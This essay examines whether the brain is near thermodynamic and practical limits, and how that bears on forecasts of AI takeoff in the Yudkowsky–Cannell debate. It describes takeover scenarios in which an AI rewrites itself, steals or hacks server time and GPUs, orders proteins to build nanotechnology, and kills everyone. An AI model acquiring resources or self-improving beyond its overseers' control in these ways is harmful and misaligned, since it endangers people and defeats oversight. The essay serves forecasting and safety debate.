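# Is the Brain Near Physical Limits? The Argument in Debates over Superintelligence, Nanotechnology and AI Takeoff

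## What does it mean for a brain to be near or far from physical limits?

The human brain runs on about 10 to 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum on the heat that most kinds of computing must give off, so we can ask how far above that minimum the brain operates. The answer matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence. If evolution left the brain far short of what matter can do, machines that match human ability might still be able to improve enormously, and might do so quickly. If the brain is already close to the best possible, machines have less room to surpass it.

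Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jacob Cannell disagree about whether the brain is near physical limits, but they measure it against different limits. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. Cannell, an engineer who works on neural networks and graphics-chip programming, argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the energy limit for a device of its size, and within a few factors of ten of the limit for a device of any size.

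Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff that lasts days to months is called fast, or hard. "Foom" is the informal name for an extremely fast takeoff in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, using each gain to make the next. Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), describes it as a jump from the ability of one person to that of a civilisation within days or hours. Physical limits matter here because an AI can keep improving itself only while there is room left to improve.

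Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of molecule-sized machines to build materials and other machines by placing atoms or molecules exactly. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in the 1980s, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose version. Living cells come closest, since their ribosomes make proteins by joining amino acids one at a time in the order a genetic message specifies. The debate over whether brains are near physical limits therefore extends to cells. Yudkowsky expects designed molecular machines to outperform cells by a wide margin, while Cannell thinks cells are already about as good as practical nanomachines get. This disagreement matters for forecasts of AI takeoff because new chips take months or years to produce, and Cannell thinks an AI would probably need nanotechnology to get vastly better hardware within days.

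### The least heat an erased bit can leave behind

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the basic result, that erasing a bit of memory releases a minimum amount of heat. Erasing a memory cell that holds either 0 or 1 means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which reduces its possible states from two to one. Entropy equals k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so halving W lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy. At temperature T, they do this by absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat.

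At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this Landauer limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). At body temperature it is about 3 per cent higher. These figures are for infinitely slow erasure, and faster erasure takes more energy. Experimenters first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012.

The argument sets a minimum energy use only for losing information, not for computing itself. Today's chips lose information constantly. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, and when the output is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it. Chips also dissipate the electrical energy that carried each signal, and neurons do much the same when ions flow through their membranes and the cell has to pump them back. Engineers call computing that works this way irreversible.

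A reversible computer would use only operations whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. One such gate leaves its first bit alone and flips the second only if the first is 1; applying it twice restores the original pair. The machine would compute an answer, copy it out, and then run the calculation backwards to clear its working memory without erasing it, recovering most of the signal energy as it went. It has no fixed minimum energy use per step. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) likewise says that the Landauer limit does not apply locally to computing that loses no information, and gives some quantum and DNA computing as examples. Reversible logic saves no energy, though, if it runs on ordinary transistors that dissipate their signal energy anyway. Cannell adds that reversible circuits are slower, larger, more complex and less tolerant of noise,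 and that engineers have not worked out how to keep their clocks in step.

### Three meanings of "limit"

The thermodynamic limit applies to every device, including reversible ones that nobody knows how to build at scale. Brains and present-day chips are both far from it.

A practical limit is the best that a stated kind of device can do under stated engineering constraints. For irreversible devices, the most important constraints are reliability and speed. A bit needs an energy barrier to stop random heat from flipping it, and the chance that heat gets over a barrier of energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At the Landauer limit, where E is kT ln 2, that chance is exactly one half, so the bit is random. This is why *Brain Efficiency* rejects the simple Landauer figure as a standard for real machines. The chance of error is about one in fifty at 0.1 electronvolts and around 2 in 10¹⁷ at 1 electronvolt.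 Cannell takes this range, roughly 6 to 56 times the Landauer limit, as the minimum energy for each elementary bit. An irreversible device dissipates that energy every time it switches, while a reversible one could have an equally high barrier and recover most of the energy.

The Pareto frontier is the set of designs in which no quality can improve without another getting worse. A design can be on this frontier and still be very far from the thermodynamic limit.

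A car can be infinitely far from a thermodynamic limit and still be near the Pareto frontier, where improving one feature means worsening another. Driving between two towns at the same altitude requires no net energy in principle, because drag approaches zero as the car slows down and perfect brakes would recover everything the motor put in. Every real car uses some energy, so its consumption is infinitely many times that minimum. But a car with four seats travelling at 100 kilometres an hour in open air has to push the air aside, and a good electric car uses perhaps twice the energy that this takes. Its designers could cut consumption further by shrinking the cabin or thinning the bodywork, but passengers would lose comfort or safety. At that point the car is near the Pareto frontier, and its distance from the thermodynamic limit doesn't matter to buyers.

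*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* applies this distinction to the factor of half a million. Yudkowsky might mean that one could build something as intelligent as a brain that uses about a millionth of the energy, without a severe sacrifice in size or speed. Cannell thinks Yudkowsky means this and that it is false. Yudkowsky might instead mean only that the brain falls far short of a hypothetical reversible computer, which Cannell accepts. Cannell's 2022 essay obscures the distinction by calling its limits "fundamental" and "thermodynamic", although they apply only to irreversible machines.

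### Kinds of efficiency

So far "efficiency" has meant energy. Cannell separates six things that the word can cover:

- energy: operations per joule;
- size: operations per unit of area or volume;
- speed: the delay before a task is done;
- operations per task: how many elements and steps a circuit needs for a given job, such as recognising an object;
- data: how much experience a learner needs to reach a given skill;
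- software: how good the learned methods are.

He leaves software out of *Brain Efficiency* and argues that the brain does well on the other five, most firmly on energy.

A brain can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford, points out in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) that a computer sorts or adds up a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. A 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. A 100-watt processor that finishes in ten microseconds uses a thousandth of a joule, some 70 million times less. The person's synapses may have used energy very efficiently, but the method needed far too much synaptic activity. Cannell concedes the point for arithmetic with large numbers and restricts his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. Yudkowsky's essay makes a separate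 claim, that the brain's software is less than 1 per cent efficient, which could be true even if its synapses were perfect.

### The brain's budget

Sources give the brain's power as 10, 15 or 20 watts, partly because they count different things. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, whose 1989 estimate Sandberg reports, took 10 watts of "usable" energy. The physicist Karlheinz Meier took 20 watts for everything. The cortex, the folded outer layer, uses about 12 watts, based on the daily glucose use given in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. Much of the total does not go to signalling. By one estimate that Sandberg cites, 38 per cent goes to keeping neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage, and 13 per cent to spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assigns only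 about 3 watts to computing and communication. Cannell uses 10 watts. Choosing 10 watts rather than 20 can change a conclusion by a factor of two, which hardly matters in a dispute over a factor of half a million.

The number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, is less certain than the number of neurons. For neurons, Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, finds that the evidence supports anything from 61 to 99 billion. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives the human cortex about 100 trillion spines, the small knobs that carry most excitatory synapses. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, or 330 trillion in roughly half a litre of cortical grey matter. Cannell uses 200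 trillion and Meier a round quadrillion, so the estimates range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

Neurons fire infrequently. Recordings from human cortex typically show mean rates of 0.1 to 1.4 spikes per second, according to *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, although some studies report 4 to 7. The higher figures are probably too high to be a brain-wide average because, by an estimate that Sandberg cites, an average above 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would require more energy than the whole brain consumes.

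Multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate gives synaptic operations per second, where one operation is the processing that follows the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Dividing the brain's total power by that number gives the energy per operation.

| Estimate | Synapses | Mean rate | Operations per second | Power | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5 per second | 10¹⁴ | 10 W | 10⁻¹³ J (about 620,000 eV) |
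| Meier, in Sandberg | 10¹⁵ | 1 per second | 10¹⁵ | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J (about 125,000 eV) |

Both results are millions of times the Landauer limit. Cannell argues that a synaptic operation is a fairly precise analogue multiplication, so it needs far more energy than the minimum for erasing one bit. His critics dispute how much more.

Brains compare worst with chips on speed. The fastest axons, the long fibres that carry spikes, conduct at up to 100 metres per second, while signals in a chip's wires travel at about half the speed of light. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 spikes per second, and a few rare types reach 1,000, while processors run at around a billion cycles per second. Chips are faster by a factor of about a million or more on both measures.

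One more quantity goes into any claim about distance from the Landauer limit, and it is the hardest to pin down: how many bits the brain erases. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* models the brain as doing 6.24 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations per second, charges 128 bits to each, and gets a minimum of 2.37 watts. Set against its 3 watts for computing, that puts the brain a mere 1.26 times above the limit. Sandberg starts instead from a simple model neuron that loses about one bit per spike. A hundred billion neurons firing once a second then erase 10¹¹ bits, which at body temperature need cost only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, and the brain comes out some eleven orders of magnitude above the limit. (Sandberg's own wattage is lower because he uses too small a value for the limit.)

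The 1.26 figure deserves little weight because it depends entirely on crediting the brain with more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, thousands of times the number of synaptic operations in the table, each at a precision that no synapse has. Sandberg calls his own figure a very weak bound. The brain's energy budget does set a ceiling, since 20 watts can power at most about 10²² erasures per second. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that was studying the brain's computing power, that this ceiling was reasonable but that the brain's real computation was almost certainly many orders of magnitude below it. David Wolpert, who works on the thermodynamics of computing, also expected estimates of this kind to be much too high. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he said that a neuron uses very complicated machinery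 to send a single bit along an axon, and he expected this process to be very far from the theoretical limits, even though some other processes in cells are highly efficient.

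## Why would a brain far from physical limits point to vastly superhuman AI?

Yudkowsky had been making a version of Wolpert's point since 2006, and he concluded from it that machines could think far faster than people and, in the end, far better. His texts up to 2021 contain three separate inferences. The first is that physics allows much better computing hardware than neurons. The second is that the brain's software is probably wasteful too, because evolution optimises recent, complicated things poorly. The third is that hardware that does quick steps one after another can use methods that need less computation than those available to hardware that has to do slow steps all at once. He usually presents the three together, which makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about all.

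### From less heat to more speed

Yudkowsky (2006) made the hardware argument most plainly in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He estimated that one synaptic operation gives off about 15,000 attojoules of heat. The Landauer limit at room temperature is 0.003 attojoules, so the ratio is about five million, which he gave as "more than a million". He also noted that the fastest axons carry signals at 150 metres per second, about one two-millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that physics permits a brain that computes a million times as fast as ours, without shrinking it, cooling it, or using reversible or quantum computing.

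A more energy-efficient brain could think faster because a brain's power equals its operations per second multiplied by the energy each operation uses. If each operation used a millionth as much energy, the brain could perform a million times as many per second without producing more heat. A mind running at that rate would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours.

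The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is that it compares a whole synaptic operation with erasing one bit at the bare Landauer limit. If reliable bits take about 1 electronvolt each, his own figure for the synapse allows a speed-up of about 90,000 times if a synaptic operation needs one such bit, and less than a thousand times if it needs a hundred. When he repeated the million-fold figure in 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, a reader reminded him that the minimum applies only to irreversible operations, a correction that helps his case. The number of bits in a synaptic operation is the more damaging issue, and Cannell later criticized his argument on that point.

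Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who co-edited the 2008 volume, took up speed in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain, on fast hardware. In the passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a person reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. To the slower of the two, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. (Bostrom is a little generous here: a one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter.)

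Bostrom lists hardware advantages other than speed. Machines can have more parts, more memory, and components that are more reliable and do not tire. Faster signals also allow a mind to be larger, because its parts must exchange signals quickly to work as a unit. In ten milliseconds, a nerve signal at 100 metres per second can travel half a metre and back, while light can travel 1,500 kilometres and back. The size of the skull limits the number of neurons, while a computer can fill a warehouse. This part of the argument needs no claim about thermodynamics, because a warehouse can hold more computing elements than a head even if each wastes more energy than a synapse does.

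### Gains that an AI can reinvest

Speed alone would give only a fast human. To argue for something vastly superior, Yudkowsky relies on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965: a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and so on. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further improvement each improvement would produce. He called this k, after the symbol in nuclear physics for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes. It took that long only because a few of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

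For an AI, k below 1 means the process fizzles. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a case in which results grow only as the logarithm of effort. An AI that puts in work w gets back log(w), adds it to its effort, and then gets log(w + log(w)). If w is a million, the first and second returns are both 13.8155 to four decimal places. If k is a little above 1, AI speeds up the world economy, gradually at first. If k is far above 1, one system races ahead of everyone else.

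Yudkowsky argues for a high k because people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers all brought gains, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge a brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its low-level algorithms. An AI could do all of this to itself. In his explosive scenario, it first rewrites its own software or buys or steals time on more servers. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins. It orders them from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular nanotechnology, which it then uses to build much faster processors.

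Physical limits put a ceiling on each of these investments, but room for better hardware does not show that better hardware would greatly increase ability. A factor of a million is twenty doublings, and if each doubling adds only one more step of ability, the AI ends up twenty steps ahead. Yudkowsky therefore needs separate evidence about returns, which he takes from human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it would have if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It concerns how quickly selection could improve minds over a few million years and does not show how far neurons are from any limit.

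### ATP synthase and Cotra's forecast

The comparison with thermodynamics came back in December 2021, for a different purpose. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, had forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive. She started from estimates of the brain's computation, worked out how much computation it might take to train a comparable machine, and asked when someone could afford it. Open Philanthropy had separately judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) are enough to match the brain, given the right software. It put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises Cotra's forecast as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

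*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky attacks this method and its predecessors. The passage on thermodynamics comes in a scene set in 1988, where he argues with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated the brain at 10¹³ operations per second, based on what the retina does, and expected strong AI around 2010. Yudkowsky answers that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about algorithms, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec's graphs covered only the first of these. Yudkowsky adds that someone who really understood minds could build one as powerful as ours with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. Another character, Humbali, asks how he can be so sure.

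The question was therefore how much computation a mind needs. If the brain uses its computation inefficiently, a well-designed mind could match it with less, and a forecast that assumes AI needs as much computation as the brain would overestimate how much it needs.

Yudkowsky answers Humbali partly with the example of ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. Protons flowing through the enzyme turn parts of it, much as water turns a turbine, and this rotation drives the reaction that forms ATP. He says the enzyme may be close to 100 per cent efficient, meaning that nearly all the energy the protons give up ends up in the ATP. He points out that it is more than 1.5 billion years old and that metabolism everywhere depends on it. Evolution therefore had time to perfect it, and any creature whose enzyme wasted energy was at a disadvantage.

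Yudkowsky contrasts ATP synthase with neurons. A resting neuron keeps a little under a tenth of a volt across its membrane by holding different concentrations of ions inside and out, and after each spike it has to burn ATP to restore them. Yudkowsky argues that every stretch of axon and dendrite moves thousands of ions just to pass a signal along. A single ion crossing a tenth of a volt releases 0.1 electronvolts, more than five times the Landauer limit. His half-million figure corresponds to roughly 90,000 such ions. By this reckoning, the brain is about two millionths as efficient as ATP synthase. In 2023 he pressed the ion argument much harder, against Cannell.

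He does not explain how he got half a million. That estimate puts the brain closer to physical limits than the figures in his 2006 chapter, which work out to five million.

### Does wasteful hardware mean wasteful software?

The passage then argues that if neurons are this wasteful, whatever software gives people general intelligence should be no better, because it is much younger and more complicated. Yudkowsky puts that software's efficiency below 1 per cent of the theoretical maximum, before counting any loss from slow or imprecise parts.

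The evidence about neurons supports this less than it appears to, partly because he measures two different kinds of efficiency. ATP synthase converts energy from one form to another, and its efficiency is the share of usable energy it preserves. This can be high because the enzyme works close to balance, and it runs backwards if the balance tips. A signal carried by a process that close to balance would drift back nearly as often as it moved forward. A neuron has to send its signal quickly and reliably, which requires it to give off more energy as heat. Some of the gap between the two therefore reflects their different jobs rather than how well evolution optimized them.

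Age does not explain the difference very well either. Animals have had neurons for over half a billion years, while ATP synthase is 1.5 to 2 billion years old. A threefold difference in age would have to explain a 500,000-fold difference in efficiency. Selection for energy efficiency in neurons was also strong, because brains need a lot of energy. If neurons are still far from the Landauer limit after such long and strong selection, one explanation is that evolution is a poor optimiser. Another is that cells that signal with ions in warm salt water could never reach the limit, in which case the gap is not evidence of poor optimisation in neurons or in software.

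Yudkowsky (2006) made a better argument for the conclusion in his earlier chapter. He explained that once many genes depend on an old one, evolution can hardly change it without breaking the others. This is why homeotic genes, which control how an embryo lays out its body, are largely the same in flies and people. His other example is ATP synthase, which has barely changed in two billion years. A part can therefore stay the same because it is excellent or because too much else depends on it. Signalling with ions may be a part of the second sort, fixed early in evolution, whereas an engineer could start again in silicon. This is a reason to expect better hardware, but it leaves open how good the brain's learned methods are, and Cannell thinks they are good.

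The ATP synthase comparison works better as a reply to the assumption that evolution must have perfected the brain because it had so long to do so. Humbali relies on something like this assumption when he asks, in effect, whether the brain might be nearly optimal. One clear case of evolution stopping far short of the optimum would shift the burden of proof back to him. It would not support a figure below 1 per cent, for which Yudkowsky offers no calculation.

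Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied to the dialogue that same month. He took the remark about 1 per cent to mean that the first human-level AI would use software well over a hundred times as efficient as the brain's. He would not bet on that for an AI built in the coming decades, whatever might be possible in principle. He also thought there was more reason to expect scientists to match how efficiently the brain uses computation than how efficiently it uses power. On that view, someone could think the brain's energy efficiency is hard to match and its algorithms are fairly easy to match, or the other way round.

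### Slow steps side by side, fast steps in a row

Yudkowsky's argument from serial speed doesn't depend on the half-million figure. A machine that does 1,000 steps one after another in a second can do the work of a machine that does 1,000 steps at the same time, by doing them in turn. The reverse often fails, because a step may need the result of the step before. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that a brain takes at most about 100 successive steps to do anything it does at the speed of perception, whereas a processor can do a billion successive steps in a second.

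His example is a word processor running on a computer with a clock speed of 100 cycles per second. It might need a billion cores, most of them looking up precomputed answers, just to keep up with the typist. An observer who counted all those operations would conclude that word processing takes an enormous amount of computation, though an ordinary chip does it with a tiny fraction as many. Counting the brain's operations may likewise overstate the computation needed for some of what it does. He also notes that transistors add two 16-bit numbers exactly, while synapses are noisy, so a circuit of neurons would need more of them to get the same sum right.

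The serial argument starts from the fact that allowing a machine more successive steps never raises the minimum number of operations a task needs, since a designer can ignore the extra steps. A machine allowed a billion steps therefore never needs more operations than one allowed a hundred, and Yudkowsky is right to treat that much as beyond dispute. The size of the reduction depends on the task. It is huge for sorting a list, as Sandberg's comparison showed, but may be small for recognising a face, because a picture has many points to process and most of that work can be done at once. Yudkowsky says a good enough builder could use more successive steps to reduce the operations that general intelligence needs, but nobody has shown by how much. A neural network can get some of the reduction without being redesigned, by calling an ordinary program for tasks like sorting a list.

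### "You're missing the point"

Under Karnofsky's reply, a commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that evolution and human researchers search for designs along different paths, so the resources one used are a poor guide to what the other will need. Cannell answered that researchers partly copy the brain, and a search that copies another's result ends at the same design whatever path it takes. The brain's efficiency would then matter. Cannell did agree with Yudkowsky that Cotra's framework put far too much weight on scaling up existing kinds of model.

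They then disagreed over Yudkowsky's main point. The commenter took it to be that one could build a general intelligence with much less hardware and fewer operations than a brain has. Cannell replied that this was the worst part of the argument, because Yudkowsky had based it on a testable claim about thermodynamics that was almost certainly wrong. He then brought up an earlier objection from a commenter called Adele, who wrote that he was missing the point because he had shown that brains economise on energy, when the quantity in question was computation. In her view, his own statement that neurons were "optimizing hard for energy efficiency at the expense of speed" made nearly everything else he had said irrelevant. Cannell answered that the sentence he had attacked was explicitly about energy, and that Yudkowsky had used it to suggest inefficiency in general.

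Cannell is right about the text, since Yudkowsky gives the figure in the 1988 scene and returns to it later, where he says he doesn't expect deep learning to be the best possible way of doing AI, just as he doesn't expect the brain to be the most efficient possible user of computation. But Adele is right about the conclusion, because if Cannell's physics holds, Yudkowsky loses only one of his reasons for thinking that a mind needs less computation than a brain uses. His arguments from serial steps and precision do not depend on energy. Her objection also implies, though neither of them said so there, that if neurons gave up speed to save energy, a builder with energy to spare can regain that speed. A brain that is excellent by Cannell's measure would then still leave a great deal of room for improvement by Bostrom's.

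### The claim in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. They write that transistors switch billions of times per second, while even unusually fast neurons spike only about a hundred times per second. If it takes 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, a transistor switching a billion times per second could do the work of a million spikes per second, about 10,000 times as many as the neuron produces. They conclude that a machine could run human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, even on modern hardware and without any improvement in the algorithms.

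Readers on LessWrong argued about the passage. At least one could not see what was wrong with it, given that nobody knows exactly which logical operations a brain performs. The problem is the figure of 1,000, which is far too low if it means all the operations that a spike causes. By Cannell's count, a neuron has about 2,300 synapses, so one spike causes about 2,300 small multiplications. A digital circuit for even a low-precision multiplication contains hundreds of transistors or more, so the total is roughly a million transistor operations. If the 1,000 means sequential steps, it is higher than necessary, because most of those transistors can switch at the same time and a signal passes through only some tens of them.

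The 10,000-fold speed-up therefore still holds as a claim about delay, provided the machine has enough transistors working in parallel, fast enough links between them, and enough electricity to run them all. It is a hundred times smaller than the figure Yudkowsky gave in 2006, and it no longer depends on the Landauer limit.

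## Why would a brain near physical limits slow an AI takeoff?

Cannell starts from the opposite estimate of the brain and ends up with a slower takeoff. At the beginning of *Brain Efficiency*, he asks how much room for improvement chips will have left once AI matches the brain. If the brain is a factor of a million short of the practical limit on energy efficiency, chips should be able to improve by roughly another factor of a million after AI reaches human level. Cannell put that at perhaps two decades of progress at the rates of the time, and he thought an intelligence explosion could squeeze it into a much shorter period. That would be a hard takeoff. (Two decades implies a doubling every year. At the traditional pace of one doubling every two years, it would take four.)

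If the brain is already close to the practical limit, engineers will use up most of the possible improvements just to match it. A human-level AI trying to design better chips would then have little left to gain, so its takeoff would be slower.

By the same reasoning, if brains are inefficient, human-level AI should probably arrive well before the end of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, but if they are efficient, it becomes possible only near the end. Cannell argues that if brains are efficient, AI will also have to resemble them, because any efficient intelligence would. Such an AI would use about as much computation and data as a brain and would need something like an upbringing.

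This inference is weak at one step, because a machine can match a brain's ability long before it matches a brain's energy use. Cannell expects the first human-level AIs to do so. In the same essay he estimates that a human-level agent running on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train most AI, would draw up to 1 kilowatt, a hundred times the brain's 10 watts. Even if the brain were exactly at the physical limit, developers could still make such an AI up to a hundred times more energy-efficient.

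Cannell doubts that AIs could quickly become much more energy-efficient. He cites estimates that a GPU at the limits of silicon technology would hold a hundred times as many transistors as one from 2021 but be only about three times as energy-efficient. He thinks further gains will take better software and neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by storing and processing information in the same place.

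### The argument Cannell was answering

In April 2023 Cannell turned this inference against Yudkowsky's forecast that AI will probably kill everyone. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he attributes four assumptions to Yudkowsky:

- The brain is inefficient hardware, far from thermodynamic limits.
- The mind is inefficient software, a "kludgy mess of spaghetti-code".
- Engineers have enormous room to improve on both, and can use nanotechnology to improve the hardware.
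- AI minds will come from a vast range of possible minds, so they will almost never share human values.

As Cannell describes the doom scenario, a team builds a human-level AI, which rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient than a brain, develops nanotechnology and kills everyone within days or hours. He argues that if the brain's hardware and software are both already efficient, the AI has little or no room for this kind of self-improvement.

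Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that these were not assumptions. He wrote that better hardware efficiency is only one of many ways AI could become much smarter than people, and that others include huge data centres and faster clock speeds. Habryka is right about the logic. Cannell's physics, if correct, rules out the scenario where an AI multiplies its own efficiency within days, but an AI could still surpass people by other routes.

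Cannell also offers evidence from the chip industry. If the brain were a million times short of the limit on energy efficiency, chips should have overtaken it well before their makers ran out of ways to shrink transistors. But TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, is approaching the limits of miniaturisation, and brains are still more efficient. This is decent evidence about conventional silicon, which dissipates its signal energy, but poor evidence about other kinds of device, because the industry has spent decades refining conventional chips and very few people work on reversible ones.

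### What puts a cap on intelligence?

Three days after the first post, Cannell made the argument more exact in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He measures an agent's intelligence by the mutual information between the actions it could take now and the future states of the world it could observe. Roughly, this is how much its choices determine what happens. High intelligence in this sense requires predicting the consequences of actions, and learning to predict them takes a lot of computation. He concludes that something like the smaller of these two products limits total intelligence:

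- intelligence per operation × operations per joule × joules
- intelligence per operation × operations per dollar × dollars

The three factors are software efficiency, hardware efficiency, and the energy or money available. Because they multiply, a hundredfold gain in each would give a millionfold gain overall.

The efficiency of the brain's hardware bears only on operations per joule. Cannell argues separately that the brain's software leaves little room for sudden large gains. Neither claim limits how much energy or money could go into running an AI, so he needs a different kind of argument to show that an AI could not quickly acquire vastly more hardware.

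Cannell looks at how an AI might get more computing power. New chips take too long to produce, and he considers nanotechnology a dead end because of his view of cells. He thinks it would at best give roughly a million brains in vats, which would use less energy but run more slowly, and would need years or decades to learn anything. That leaves existing chips, but renting or hacking a few more computers would not help much, because the AI's training would already have needed one of the largest supercomputers. Cannell points out that even his home machine was within a factor of ten thousand of the biggest.

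### How long would one round of self-improvement take?

Cannell assumes that an AI improves itself by designing a better architecture or learning method and then training a new model with it. Each round therefore takes at least as long as a training run. To estimate the shortest possible run, he supposes that the AI has every high-end GPU in the world.

He estimates the number of GPUs from Nvidia's sales. Nvidia had annual revenue of $27 billion and a flagship chip priced at about $27,000, so it could have sold at most a million in a year. Since it sells other products too, he puts the real number at a few hundred thousand. These chips lose most of their value in a few years, so he estimates that fewer than a million were in use. Each does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a million of them would do 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a day, which he rounds to 10²⁶.

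Cannell estimates the size of the training run from the brain, which performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. He thinks a GPU might need up to 10¹⁶ operations per second to do the same work. Over a billion seconds, or 32 years, that comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. GPUs are also slow at fetching data from memory, whereas a synapse stores its own data. A GPU performs only about 10¹² memory operations per second, a thousandth of its arithmetic speed, so a million GPUs would need 28 hours for 10²³ memory operations, the same time as for 10²⁶ arithmetic ones. Cannell settles on 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations to train a human-level system and assumes that each further level of ability takes ten times as many.

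The table shows the time that runs of different sizes would take if the chips worked together perfectly. The row for 100,000 chips is based on Cannell's guess that an AI could rent about a tenth of the stock at any one time.

| Chips in use | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
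| 10 million | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

Cannell says that if human level takes 10²⁶ operations, a million chips cannot quite get an AI one level higher in a week. This is correct, since the next run would take 12 days. He also says that if human level takes only 10²⁴ operations, the AI could perhaps get three levels higher in a week, but by his own numbers it would get only two. The first two levels together take about 31 hours, and the third takes another 12 days. He adds that the gap between successive GPT models seems to be a hundredfold rather than tenfold. In that case, an AI starting from 10²⁴ would gain one level in just over a day and then take almost four months to gain the next.

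He may be counting too few chips, though. *Brain Efficiency* put Nvidia's output in 2021 alone at 5 × 10²¹ operations per second, five times what his million GPUs can do. That later count of a million covers only flagship AI chips, which are the easiest to link for training. An AI that could also use everyone's gaming cards would have much more computing power, but it would have to train over slow connections.

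Cannell thinks this kind of explosion is unlikely because it would require four things at once. The AI would need the money or hacking skill to control a large share of the world's GPUs for at least a day, and renting all of them would cost over $1 million an hour. It would need a much better design than rival teams had. The requirements for human-level training would have to be at the low end of his range. And the AI would need a way to train across the whole planet without losing much efficiency. Otherwise, he estimates, it could use only a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power, and a run that would otherwise take 12 days would take between four months and three years.

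The world's stock of chips and its largest training runs have both grown since 2023. If the computation needed for human-level AI is fixed by comparison with the brain, ten times as many chips make every run ten times faster, as the table shows. But if the first human-level AI comes out of one of the largest runs, the time needed for further runs depends on how much of the world's stock that run used. Suppose a developer trains its best model on 1 per cent of the world's chips for 100 days. The whole stock could repeat that run in one day and complete one ten times as large in ten days. If the developer used 5 per cent of the stock, the larger run would take fifty days. These times are the same however many chips the world has. Growth in chips therefore loosens Cannell's bound only if the stock grows faster than the largest training runs.

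The firmest result of Cannell's calculation is that a millionfold increase in training computation within a week would be impossible, however efficient the brain is. Starting from a human-level run of only 10²⁴ operations, the increase would take about 1.7 billion of his chips.

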